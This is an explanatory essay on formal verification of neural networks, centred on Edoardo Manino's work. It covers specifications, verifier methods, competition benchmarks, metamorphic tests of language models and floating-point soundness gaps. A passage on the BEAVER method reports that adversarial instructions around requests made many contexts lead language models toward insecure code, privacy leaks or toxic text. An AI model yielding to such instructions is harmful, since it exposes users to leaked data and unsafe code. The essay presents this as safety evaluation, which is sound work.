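# Edoardo Manino on what formal verification can guarantee for AI safety

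## Manino's work and what it means to prove something about a neural network

Edoardo Manino is a computer scientist who works on proving that neural networks, and the programs that run them, behave as required. He is a Lecturer in AI Security in the Systems and Software Security group at the University of Manchester. According to the university's page *Edoardo Manino*, his background is in Bayesian machine learning, which reasons with explicit probabilities, and he earned a PhD in it at Southampton in 2020. He moved to verification as a research associate on EnnCore, a joint project of Manchester and Liverpool. According to UKRI's grant record, *EnnCore*, one aim of the project was to reason about networks as actually implemented, including the hardware and software underneath them. His public record consists of papers, slides from talks, a seminar abstract and his work for VNN-COMP, the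 yearly international competition of neural network verifiers. The competition's site, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, lists him as one of two benchmark chairs for 2026. The talks present his own views, while most of the papers present positions he shares with co-authors, sometimes ten of them.

### The form of a property

Formal verification means proving by mathematical reasoning, usually automated, that a system satisfies a stated property for every allowed input. Testing cannot do this when inputs vary continuously, since infinitely many untested inputs lie between any two tested ones. For the purposes of verification, a trained neural network is a fixed function $f$ that turns one list of numbers (pixel values, sensor readings) into another (a score for each possible answer, say). Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification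 at the Software Level*, give the usual form of a safety property for such a function:

$$x \in \mathcal{D}_{in} \implies f(x) \in \mathcal{D}_{out}$$

The property to be proved is that for every input in one set, $\mathcal{D}_{in}$, the network's output lies in another set. The first set is called the pre-condition and the second the post-condition. An input that satisfies the pre-condition but whose output violates the post-condition is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute the property. The network's behavior on inputs outside $\mathcal{D}_{in}$ does not affect the proof.

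The best-known property of this form grew out of a weakness that researchers found in image classifiers more than a decade ago: a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can flip the network's answer. Local robustness is the absence of that weakness around one particular input $c$:

$$\arg\max f(x) = \arg\max f(c) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ such that } \|x - c\| \le \epsilon$$

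Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed, the double bars measure the size of a change (often as the largest change to any single pixel), and $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest score. For networks that output a quantity instead of a class, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Manino co-wrote, requires that the output change by no more than some small $\delta$. Both properties are local, so each photograph needs its own proof.

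### How a verifier reaches a verdict

A toy network small enough to check by hand shows most of what a verifier does. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units built from the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad \text{margin} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The network keeps its class as long as the margin is positive. At the input (1.0, 0.5) the hidden units are 1.5 and 0.5, so the margin is 0.5. If each input can move by up to 0.1, does the class hold everywhere in the resulting square?

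The method that takes the least computation works through the network one unit at a time, computing each unit's range from the ranges of its inputs. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference $x_1 - x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.7. The worst combination is the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, which gives 1.3 − 1.4 = −0.1. So the margin is at least −0.1, but its true minimum might be above or below zero. The bound is loose because $h_1$ is lowest when $x_1$ is 0.9 and $h_2$ is highest when $x_1$ is 1.1, so no single input produces both.

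Exact reasoning accounts for that dependence. Since the difference never falls below 0.3, both ReLUs pass their input through unchanged over the whole square, and the margin simplifies to $(x_1 + x_2) - 2(x_1 - x_2) = 3x_2 - x_1$. Its lowest value is 3 × 0.4 − 1.1 = 0.1, which is positive, and this proves that the class holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square.

The cheap method can get there too if the verifier first cuts the square into pieces. Five are enough:

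| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Lowest h1 | Highest h2 | Margin at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 to 1.05 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| 1.05 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

If each input may move by 0.2, the property is false. The input (1.2, 0.3) gives $h_1$ = 1.5, $h_2$ = 0.9 and a margin of −0.3, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. The lowest possible margin reaches zero when the allowed movement is 0.125. If each input may move by 0.3, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ runs from −0.1 to 1.1, so the second ReLU may be on or off, and the verifier has to treat the two cases separately. With the ReLU off, the margin is $x_1 + x_2$, which is always positive here, so the property holds in that case. With it on, the margin is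 again $3x_2 - x_1$, which falls to −0.7 at the input (1.3, 0.2).

In his talk *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (May 2026), Manino sorts the field's algorithms into these same ingredients: propagating sets through the network, encoding the question for a solver, and searching by splitting it into sub-problems. Real tools combine them. An early landmark was the solver *Reluplex*, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built by extending a standard method for systems of linear inequalities to handle ReLUs. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ on/off combinations, far too many to enumerate, so Reluplex first tries to repair a candidate solution and splits on a ReLU only when the repairs keep failing. Tighter bounds also helped. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined whether each of the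 others was on or off.

Newer tools rely more on propagation, but they bound each unit with linear functions instead of plain ranges. These bounds are sharper because they preserve some of the dependence that the toy calculation lost. When a ReLU may be on or off, the tools enclose its kink between two straight lines and tune the slope of the lower line to tighten the final result. They split only if that fails. Manino and colleagues consider this combination of adjustable linear bounds and splitting the most effective current approach.

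A verifier can return one of three verdicts. "Safe" means that no input satisfying the pre-condition breaks the post-condition. "Counterexample" means that the tool has found an input that does. "Unknown" means that the bounds stayed too loose or the time ran out, so it is not evidence either way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), including Manino, describes how the competition scores these verdicts. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

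A "safe" verdict requires more trust in the verifier than a reported violation does. When two tools disagree, the organisers take the input from the tool that reported a violation and run the network on it. There is no equally quick check for "safe", so that verdict is only as reliable as the verifier's soundness, meaning that whatever it declares safe really is safe. Verifiers can contain bugs like any other program, which is why Manino contributed a benchmark to the competition. He generated 100 logic puzzles, half with a solution and half without, and translated each into a small ReLU network that has a counterexample if and only if the puzzle has a solution. He therefore knew the right verdict for every network in advance, and a tool that returns "safe" for a solvable puzzle must have a bug.

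### Three classes of property

Local robustness is one property among many. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the properties that people verify into three classes.

Geometric properties refer only to distances between inputs and between outputs, not to what the numbers represent. One example is local robustness. Another is local equivalence, which requires two networks, such as an original and a compressed copy, to give similar outputs on the same input.

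Hyper-properties, as the paper uses the term, are guarantees that must hold for every input, including inputs far from the data. The standard example is global robustness, which means that no two nearby inputs receive very different outputs. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested it by placing two copies of a network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and they succeeded only on small networks. Global robustness also has a conceptual problem for classifiers, because any network that divides a continuous input space into more than one class has boundaries, and two inputs on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close. Some researchers have therefore proposed a weaker version that allows non-robust behaviour near the boundary.

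Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs and outputs stand for. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and the oldest benchmark in the field. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified avionics hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs and takes five measurements: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network outputs a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

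Property 3 states that if the intruder is straight ahead and coming closer, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues turned that sentence into numbers:

- The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, at an angle of at most 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) to either side of straight ahead.
- Its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly head-on.
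- The aircraft itself flies at 980 feet per second or more, the intruder at 960 or more.
- The score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five.

Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours of total computing time. The other three networks cover situations in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the two aircraft will not reach the same altitude for a minute or more. Even this concrete property is narrower than its English version. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder at −3.12 radians is also flying almost straight at the aircraft, but the proof does not cover it because that heading falls outside the pre-condition.

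The same system also produced the other two verdicts. Property 7 was that one of the networks never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. It covered almost the whole input space, and Reluplex ran out of time. Property 8 restricted what the network could advise after an earlier "weak left". Reluplex found a counterexample where the network's advice differed from the lookup table it was meant to replace, a discrepancy that simulations had already suggested.

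Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness at five arbitrarily chosen inputs of one ACAS Xu network. At one input, they found counterexamples for every radius $\epsilon$ down to 0.05 and proved robustness only once they reduced $\epsilon$ to 0.025. At another, the network was robust even at $\epsilon$ = 0.1, but that proof took about four hours, compared with six seconds for $\epsilon$ = 0.01. A robustness result therefore holds for one input and one radius, and does not establish that the network is robust at that radius around other inputs.

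In practice, robustness is the most common property to verify. In a May 2026 talk, Manino counted the kinds of property in the 2025 VNN-COMP benchmarks: 13 of classification robustness, 5 of domain-specific properties, 4 of robustness for networks that output a quantity, and 2 each of monotonicity (a larger input must give a larger output), neural certificates (networks that serve as evidence that a controlled system stays stable) and everything else. The total is 28 for 25 benchmarks because a benchmark can contain more than one kind. For example, a Collins Aerospace benchmark on predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts has three. Choosing what to prove is hard, and benchmark authors have most often chosen the property that requires the least knowledge of what a network is for.

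### What a robustness proof leaves open

The formula for local robustness compares $f(x)$ with $f(c)$, the network's output at the centre, regardless of whether $f(c)$ is correct. If a network misclassifies a photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a proof of robustness around that photograph guarantees the same mistake on every image close to it. A network that assigns every input to the same class is robust everywhere.

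Some benchmark authors partly fix this by replacing $\arg\max f(c)$ with the correct label. The fix works only for inputs that somebody has already labelled, and it assumes that the label stays correct throughout the neighbourhood. It also does not change the network's overall error rate. Two small vision transformers in the 2025 competition classify about 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, even though a verifier may well prove them robust around many individual images.

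The other gap is the small distance from each example that the specification covers. For those two networks, the benchmark sets $\epsilon$ at 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale of a pixel. A second photograph of the same object, taken a moment later from a slightly different angle, would normally lie far outside that range. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a property would ideally cover all the inputs a network will receive in operation, but in most cases nobody has a precise definition of that set, so the common practice is to approximate it with small regions around the examples in a dataset. Training does not fill the gap either, because it puts no constraints on what a network does with inputs unlike its data, as Manino points out in an earlier talk, *A Tale of Two Oracles*.

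The toy network has the same gap. The proof around (1.0, 0.5) is complete and correct, but at (2.0, 0.5) the margin is −0.5, so the class has changed. That change may be a fault or the correct behavior, and no verifier can determine which until someone specifies the right answer for that input.

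## Why a proof is only as good as its specification

Manino claims that formal methods are "the key" to four open problems, "as long as we can settle on an unambiguous specification". The problems are consistent behaviour in language models, machine learning over encrypted data, compressing networks with guaranteed limits on the error, and bug-free floating-point software (software that computes with rounded, finite-precision numbers). He makes the claim in the abstract for a February 2025 seminar, published on the University of Manchester's *AI Security* (2025) page.

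That condition is easier to meet for some of the four than for others. For compression and encrypted inference, the original network can serve as the specification, since the new version only has to give nearly the same outputs. For floating-point software, an engineer can require that no calculation overflows. Consistent behaviour in a language model has no ready-made standard, so someone has to decide which sentences should get the same answer. In his May 2026 slides, Manino still wrote that the field "just" (his quotation marks) needs to agree on which properties it cares about.

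### The requirements paradox

His talk *A Tale of Two Oracles* gives an argument for why the agreement is so hard to reach. In software testing, an oracle is a source of the correct answer for any possible input. Testing a system exhaustively would require an oracle, but anyone who had one could use it instead of the system. Manino applies this to machine learning and calls the result the requirements paradox:

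1. People use machine learning where they have examples of a task but no full set of requirements for it.
2. Training does not supply the missing requirements. It only minimises the average error on the $N$ examples, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f(x_i), y_i)$, where $L$ measures how far the network's output is from the right answer $y_i$, and leaves other inputs unconstrained.
3. With a full set of requirements, nobody would need machine learning, because the requirements would already be an oracle.

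If all three hold, the systems that people most want to prove correct are the ones for which nobody can state what "correct" means.

The second premise is solid. Cordeiro and colleagues make the related point that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because robustness concerns inputs that are in no dataset. They conclude that programs learned from data need written properties just as hand-written programs do, and call the usual division between the two kinds of program an "unfortunate dichotomy".

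The third premise is too strong, because a way to check answers is not always a practical way to find them. One example is finding the two primes whose product is a given number. The specification is complete, and a computer can check any proposed answer almost instantly by multiplying. But finding the primes is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty, as Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains. The public factoring record is 896 bits, or about 270 decimal digits, according to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026). RSA-2048, which protects online finance, uses 2,048-bit numbers, and even the cryptographic discoveries that OpenAI and Anthropic made in late 2026 did not break it, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

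Software engineers had a version of this argument decades ago. Hayes and Jones (1989), in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable*, warned against restricting specification languages to statements that a machine can run. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, replied that specifications thought to be non-executable can be made to run. Manino's paradox depends on how long they would take. If a computer can list the possible answers and check each one, then a complete specification already gives us a program that tries candidates until one passes. An image classifier with ten classes would need at most ten checks, so a complete and checkable definition of each class really would make the network unnecessary. For a 2,048-bit number, there would be too many candidates to check in any practical amount of time.

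People have also used learned systems when they already had the full specification. The rules of logic settle whether a mathematical proof is valid but give no practical way to find one, and in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis. ACAS Xu's developers already had a complete lookup table and trained networks only to save memory. Manino allows for such cases in his talk, where his other paradox, about compressed networks, starts from an oracle that is too resource-intensive to run.

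People most often use neural networks for tasks that lack a complete specification. Nobody has fully defined what a pedestrian looks like in an image, for example, or what makes a film review positive. A verifier cannot prove that a network gets these right on every input, because there is no formal statement of "right" to prove. When a full specification exists and only finding answers is hard, checking each answer as it arrives may be simpler than proving anything about the network.

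### Properties that need no correct answers

Manino responds to the paradox by formalising as many safety properties as possible without waiting for a complete set. His list includes robustness, monotonicity, fairness and the absence of backdoors. He observes that such properties only specify what a system must not do. A network could satisfy all of them and still be wrong about most of its inputs.

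He also observes that many of them are metamorphic properties, an idea that software testers introduced in 1998. A metamorphic property relates the outputs of a system on several related inputs, without reference to the correct output for any of them. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

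If the inputs satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_i$, the outputs must satisfy the relation $\mathcal{R}_o$. Local robustness is one example, where two images that are close must have matching classes. Language allows more variety. In the longer version of his talk, Manino gives the example of a program that rates the sentiment of a lukewarm concert review. Adding the insult "and you are lame!" must make the rating more negative, whatever it was before. Another example tests for gender bias in a program that has to name the harpist after reading that John is not the harpist and Mary is. Swapping the two names in the text must also swap them in the answer.

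Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, found that earlier properties for language all started from a single text and a modified copy of it. They proposed starting from two unrelated texts. Take the film reviews "Light, cute and forgettable." and "A masterpiece four years in the making." The network scores both, and the tester notes which it rates as more positive. The tester then puts "Thank you." in front of each review and has the network score them again. The prefix may shift both scores, but it should not change their order:

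$$s(x_1) > s(x_2) \iff s(x_1') > s(x_2')$$

Here $s$ is the network's positivity score and $x'$ is the review with the added text. Nobody has to label either review, and every review can be paired with every other, so the number of tests grows with the square of the dataset. From 10,605 reviews, Manino and colleagues generated more than 112 million pairs. They ran them on a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, that had been further trained to judge sentiment, and repeated the experiment with six added texts:

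| Added text | Position | Pairs violating the property |
|---|---|---|
| My friends were happy, though. | End | 10.0% |
| Anyway, the sound of the rain outside was soothing. | End | 9.0% |
| As always: popcorn and coke make everything better! | End | 7.8% |
| Thank you. | Start | 6.8% |
| I watched this movie with my brother. | Start | 5.7% |
| Here is my review: | Start | 4.5% |

They judged the model "fairly systematic", and some of the violations may not be faults. The worst result came from a sentence ending in "though", which makes a natural contrast after a bad review but an odd one after a good review. A careful human reader might therefore also change the order of a close pair of reviews.

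The results for individual reviews show that a network can be consistent and still wrong. One review that began "Intended to be a comedy about relationships" and went on to call the film "wretched" had no violations under any of the six texts, but the network had wrongly classified it as positive. The network also misclassified a review that praised a director as "surprisingly brilliant" as negative, again with no violations.

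Two further experiments in the same paper had much worse results. One tested whether a model that judges if one sentence follows from another builds its answer from the meanings of the parts, and about 41 per cent of some 9 million tests failed, which is close to chance. The other tested transitivity. If a model predicts that A is a synonym of B and B a synonym of C, it should also predict that A is a synonym of C. For English, it failed to do so in 81 per cent of the tests. But that property is itself questionable, since many words have more than one meaning. "Jump" is a synonym of "spring", and "spring" of "fountain", but "jump" does not mean "fountain", so a model proved to satisfy strict transitivity would get some words wrong.

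All of these results come from tests, and even 112 million pairs cover only the reviews in one dataset. To prove the "Thank you." property for every possible pair of reviews, a verifier would have to analyze four runs of the network at once.

Cho and colleagues have since applied the method to larger language models. They collected 191 metamorphic relations, including the pairwise sentiment test, from 44 papers and ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18 per cent of about 560,000 tests failed. They examined 937 failures by hand and found that only about 60 per cent were real faults. They attribute most of the false alarms to the method's limits on language, where an automatic rewording can change what a sentence means. Those models are now well behind the best ones, so the 18 per cent failure rate is not a guide to current systems. The method is still in use.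 *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) investigates whether checking that a rewording preserves the meaning makes the tests more valid.

### Inputs that nobody has defined

The pre-condition of a property is often as hard to write as the required output. Ideally it would cover exactly the inputs that a network will receive in operation, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the data manifold. They see no reason to require any particular behaviour from the network on any other input.

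Engineers can at least give a physical range for each of an aircraft controller's five measurements, but nobody can write a formula for every scene a car's camera might record. The usual substitute is to specify small regions around the training examples. These regions leave out most ordinary scenes and include patterns of pixel noise that no camera would produce. Specifying them can also take a lot of text. In the standard format that verifiers used when the paper appeared, specifying robustness around one small image took a couple of thousand lines, and a training set can contain hundreds of millions of items. Two newer specification languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, shorten the specification by letting its author refer to a dataset file, but the proof still covers only the regions around the examples.

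The restriction to normal operation is also open to objection. Attackers choose inputs because they are abnormal, and a broken sensor can produce readings unlike anything in the data. Even a specification that covered the data manifold perfectly would leave out some of the situations that worry safety engineers most.

### The embedding gap

Even when engineers can state a property in real-world terms, such as metres, speeds and yes-or-no answers, a verifier cannot use it directly. The network receives lists of numbers that other code has converted from those quantities. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect the real-world terms to the network's inputs.

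Their simplest example is an input with two possible values, "Yes" and "No", which the program encodes as 0.0 and 1.0. An exact specification would require the input to be either 0.0 or 1.0. But each "or" greatly increases the verifier's work, and 20 such inputs have about a million combinations. The common solution is to allow every value from 0.0 to 1.0, including values such as 0.97 that mean nothing.

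This shortcut is cautious, because the wider range still contains both real answers and a "safe" verdict holds for them. But the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97 and reject a network that handles "Yes" and "No" correctly. With text, the range can be both too wide and too narrow, because a region of vectors around an encoded sentence may include sentences with a different meaning and miss others with the same one. *NLP Verification* (2024) argues that anyone verifying language networks has to measure this mismatch.

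To carry a proof from the network to the whole program, Cordeiro and colleagues split it into three lemmas. They take the scheme from Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, a paper on which Manino was not an author, and its worked example makes the lemmas concrete. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide in a shifting cross-wind. A sensor measures its distance from the centre line, with an error of up to 0.25. A small network takes the current reading $x$ and the previous reading $y$, and outputs a change $c(x, y)$ to the car's sideways velocity. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the car must never leave the road. The property that the controller needs is:

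$$|x| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |y| \le 3.25 \implies |c(x, y) + 2x - y| < 1.25$$

The network never sees metres, however. The program first converts each reading to $\hat{x} = (x + 4)/8$, so that readings from −4 to 4 become numbers from 0 to 1. In those units, the same property of the network $f$ is:

$$0.09375 \le \hat{x}, \hat{y} \le 0.90625 \implies |f(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) + 16\hat{x} - 8\hat{y} - 4| < 1.25$$

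Few people would recognise a road in that formula, or notice if one of its numbers were wrong. The three lemmas are:

- **Network.** The trained network satisfies the property in converted units. A neural network verifier proves this.
- **Connection.** Any network that satisfies the property in converted units also satisfies the property in metres once the program adds the conversion.
- **System.** Any controller that satisfies the property in metres keeps the car on the road.

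The system lemma follows from a short calculation. When the property is combined with the equations of motion, the old position and velocity cancel out. The car's next distance from the centre is then less than the sum of three allowances: 0.75 for sensor errors, 1.25 for the controller's tolerance and 1 for the next shift in the wind. These add up to 3 metres, the distance from the centre to the edge. The next sensor reading is therefore within 3.25, so the controller's property applies again, and the argument repeats for every later step. Daggitt and colleagues checked this proof in Agda, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The guarantee still depends on the assumptions about the wind and the sensor, so it doesn't cover gusts stronger than those assumed.

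No existing kind of tool was suited to proving the connection lemma in general, although the lemma looks trivial for one line of arithmetic. Neural network verifiers cannot handle arbitrary conversion code. Programs like Agda can, but the user would have to write out a property that may involve tens of thousands of inputs. Engineers therefore tended to write the specification three times, for training, for verification and for the system proof, and to judge informally that the versions matched. Vehicle lets them write it once, in metres, and generates the other versions.

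That helps when the real-world property exists. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) still describes verifiers as limited to narrow, low-level specifications, while people state their requirements at a higher level. It proposes generating the low-level version automatically, but any such generator needs a precise requirement to start from. A lane-keeping controller has one because distance from the centre of a road is a number, but nobody has defined "pedestrian" in terms that a proof about a pedestrian detector could use.

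## How large a network can be verified, and whether the proof covers the running code

Even when an engineer has written a precise property, a verifier may not finish checking it. Any proof it produces usually applies to the network as a mathematical function on real numbers, which differs slightly from the function a computer runs.

### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Deciding whether a counterexample exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution to such a problem is quick, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. Katz and colleagues proved this in 2017 by showing that a ReLU network can encode any puzzle of a standard type from logic. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause in a list true.

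Manino and colleagues use a version of this encoding in their work on floating-point verification. Take the clause "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It fails only when $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$, and a single unit can detect that case:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

The unit outputs 1 for the failing assignment and 0 for the other seven. The network has one such unit per clause. Its first output is 1 minus the sum of these units' outputs, so it reaches 1 only if no clause fails.

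A clause can appear to hold when its variables have fractional values. With all three at 0.5, for example, the unit gives 0. A second output therefore adds up $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ over all the variables, which is zero only if each of them is exactly 0 or 1. Manino and colleagues introduced this check after noticing that the one in the 2017 proof accepts every value between 0 and 1. The safety property is that no input makes the first output 1 and the second 0. Any counterexample solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve every puzzle quickly.

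NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many real instances are easier. In the 2025 VNN-COMP, three tools settled all 100 puzzle networks that Manino contributed, which had up to 100 variables. PyRAT, which came third overall, found a counterexample for all 50 solvable puzzles but proved only 9 of the 50 unsolvable ones safe. A counterexample requires only one assignment that solves the puzzle, while a proof of safety requires ruling out every assignment.

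### What the largest results cover

Manino closed his May 2026 talk by saying that verification "scales to models with 100M+ params" (parameters are the numbers a network learns in training). Earlier in the talk, he listed scaling to "(very) large networks" as the remaining challenge. The table below compares some of the network sizes on his slides with the results Kaulen and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2025 competition.

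| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| cGAN (generated road images) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 200 |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 200 |
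| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 1,080 |

Only one network in the competition has more than 100 million parameters. VGGNet16 is an image classifier from 2014, and each of its 18 properties covers changes to one photograph. The smallest regions let a single pixel vary, and the largest let all 150,528 colour values vary. When only one pixel varies, most ReLUs are likely to stay on or stay off throughout the region, so a verifier can treat much of the network as linear, as in the toy example with two inputs. The next two largest networks have only five and two inputs, so few values can vary. The number of ReLUs that can switch within the region is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the parameter count.

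The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, but α,β-CROWN settled only 125 of their 200 properties. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain more kinds of non-linear operation than a simple ReLU network, and a verifier has to bound each one. The benchmark uses networks with only two or three layers and replaces one of the standard operations to make them easier to verify. It also excludes images for which a quick search found a counterexample or a simple method found a proof, so the 62.5 per cent success rate applies to the harder cases.

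In safeNLP, a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A small network then sorts these lists into two classes, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Each property covers a box around the encodings of several rewordings of one sentence. The proofs do not cover Sentence-BERT, so the embedding gap remains.

Verification tools have improved considerably on the ACAS Xu benchmark. In 2017, Reluplex ran out of time on property 7. By 2025, three tools could settle all 186 properties in the benchmark, including that one, with a limit of about two minutes per property. But Manino and colleagues describe networks with more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge.

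### Guarantees for language models

Gagandeep Singh is more optimistic about verifying the largest models. In his seminar abstract *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI*, he objects that people often dismiss formal verification as "too rigid, complex, or unscalable" for frontier systems. He argues that new methods can certify properties such as secure code generation, and calls for substantial investment in them.

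One such method comes from his group at the University of Illinois. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, start from the fact that a language model does not have one fixed response to a prompt. At each step, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program draws one at random. The quantity to bound is the total probability of acceptable responses:

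$$P = \sum_{s \text{ acceptable}} \mu(s)$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability that the model produces the complete response $s$, and a separate program checks whether $s$ is acceptable. BEAVER starts with an empty response and repeatedly takes the most probable unresolved response. If that response is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of each continuation. If it is complete, the checker passes or fails it.

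Suppose responses with a total probability of 55 per cent have passed, 25 per cent have failed and 20 per cent remain unexplored. $P$ must then lie between 55 and 75 per cent, whatever the unexplored responses contain. If the developer requires $P$ to be at least 90 per cent, BEAVER can already certify the prompt as risky. Random sampling could only estimate $P$ and might miss rare failures.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the largest about 500 times the size of VGGNet16. The tasks concerned leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic language. With the same budget, BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times more risky prompts than a verifier based on sampling.

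BEAVER can handle models of this size because it only has to run them on one prompt at a time. It covers many possible outputs for that prompt, and changing one word of the prompt requires a new calculation. A robustness proof, by contrast, covers infinitely many inputs, each with one output.

To reach beyond individual prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled adversarial instructions placed around the same request. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of such contexts were risky, for every model and task. This estimate describes a share of the distribution they chose, so it does not determine whether a particular unsampled prompt is safe, and an attacker can write prompts that the distribution makes very unlikely. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so the guarantee also depends on the checker.

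Singh is therefore right that size alone does not rule out formal guarantees. But a bound for one prompt at 70 billion parameters concerns a different question from the VGGNet16 result, so it does not extend that result to a larger network.

### From real numbers to running code

Neural network verifiers usually assume real-number arithmetic, which has unlimited precision. But most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, typically with 32 bits per number, which rounds each number to about seven significant decimal digits. Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting mismatch between the verified network and the running program the "implementation gap".

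Because of rounding, the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 1. ONNX, the standard file format for networks in verification, does not specify the order of all the operations. Parallel processors can change that order, and machine learning software may switch algorithms or merge layers to save time. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which repeating the same training run on different platforms changed a network's accuracy by 2.9 per cent.

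SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, shows how rounding can break a proved property:

$$\mathrm{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{|x| + 1}$$

Over the real numbers, it always rises as $x$ rises. Manino and colleagues give two inputs for which the 32-bit version falls:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| x | 15.0 | 15.00000286 |
| Exact denominator | 16.0 | 16.00000286 |
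| Denominator after rounding | 16.0 | 16.0000038 |
| Exact SoftSign | 0.9375 | 0.93750001 |
| SoftSign in 32 bits | 0.9375 | 0.93749994 |

Just above 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000019 apart. The second denominator falls exactly halfway between two of them, and the usual rule for ties rounds it up. Dividing by the rounded number makes the result slightly too small. So a correct proof that the SoftSign formula never decreases does not hold for the program.

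The drop is only 0.00000006, which would be too small to matter in most applications. A property that holds with a wide margin, such as the 0.1 in the toy network, would still hold despite errors of that size. The danger is greater when the margin is tiny, when errors build up over many layers, or when somebody designs a network to exploit them. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found that none of the verifiers they tested was sound for networks as deployed.

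Counterexamples that a verifier reports can also fail to hold in the running program. In a talk on *NeuroCodeBench*, their first benchmark of neural network code, Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023) described a small network for which five verifiers had reported counterexamples. When they translated the network into C code, compiled it and ran it on those inputs, none of the inputs broke the property.

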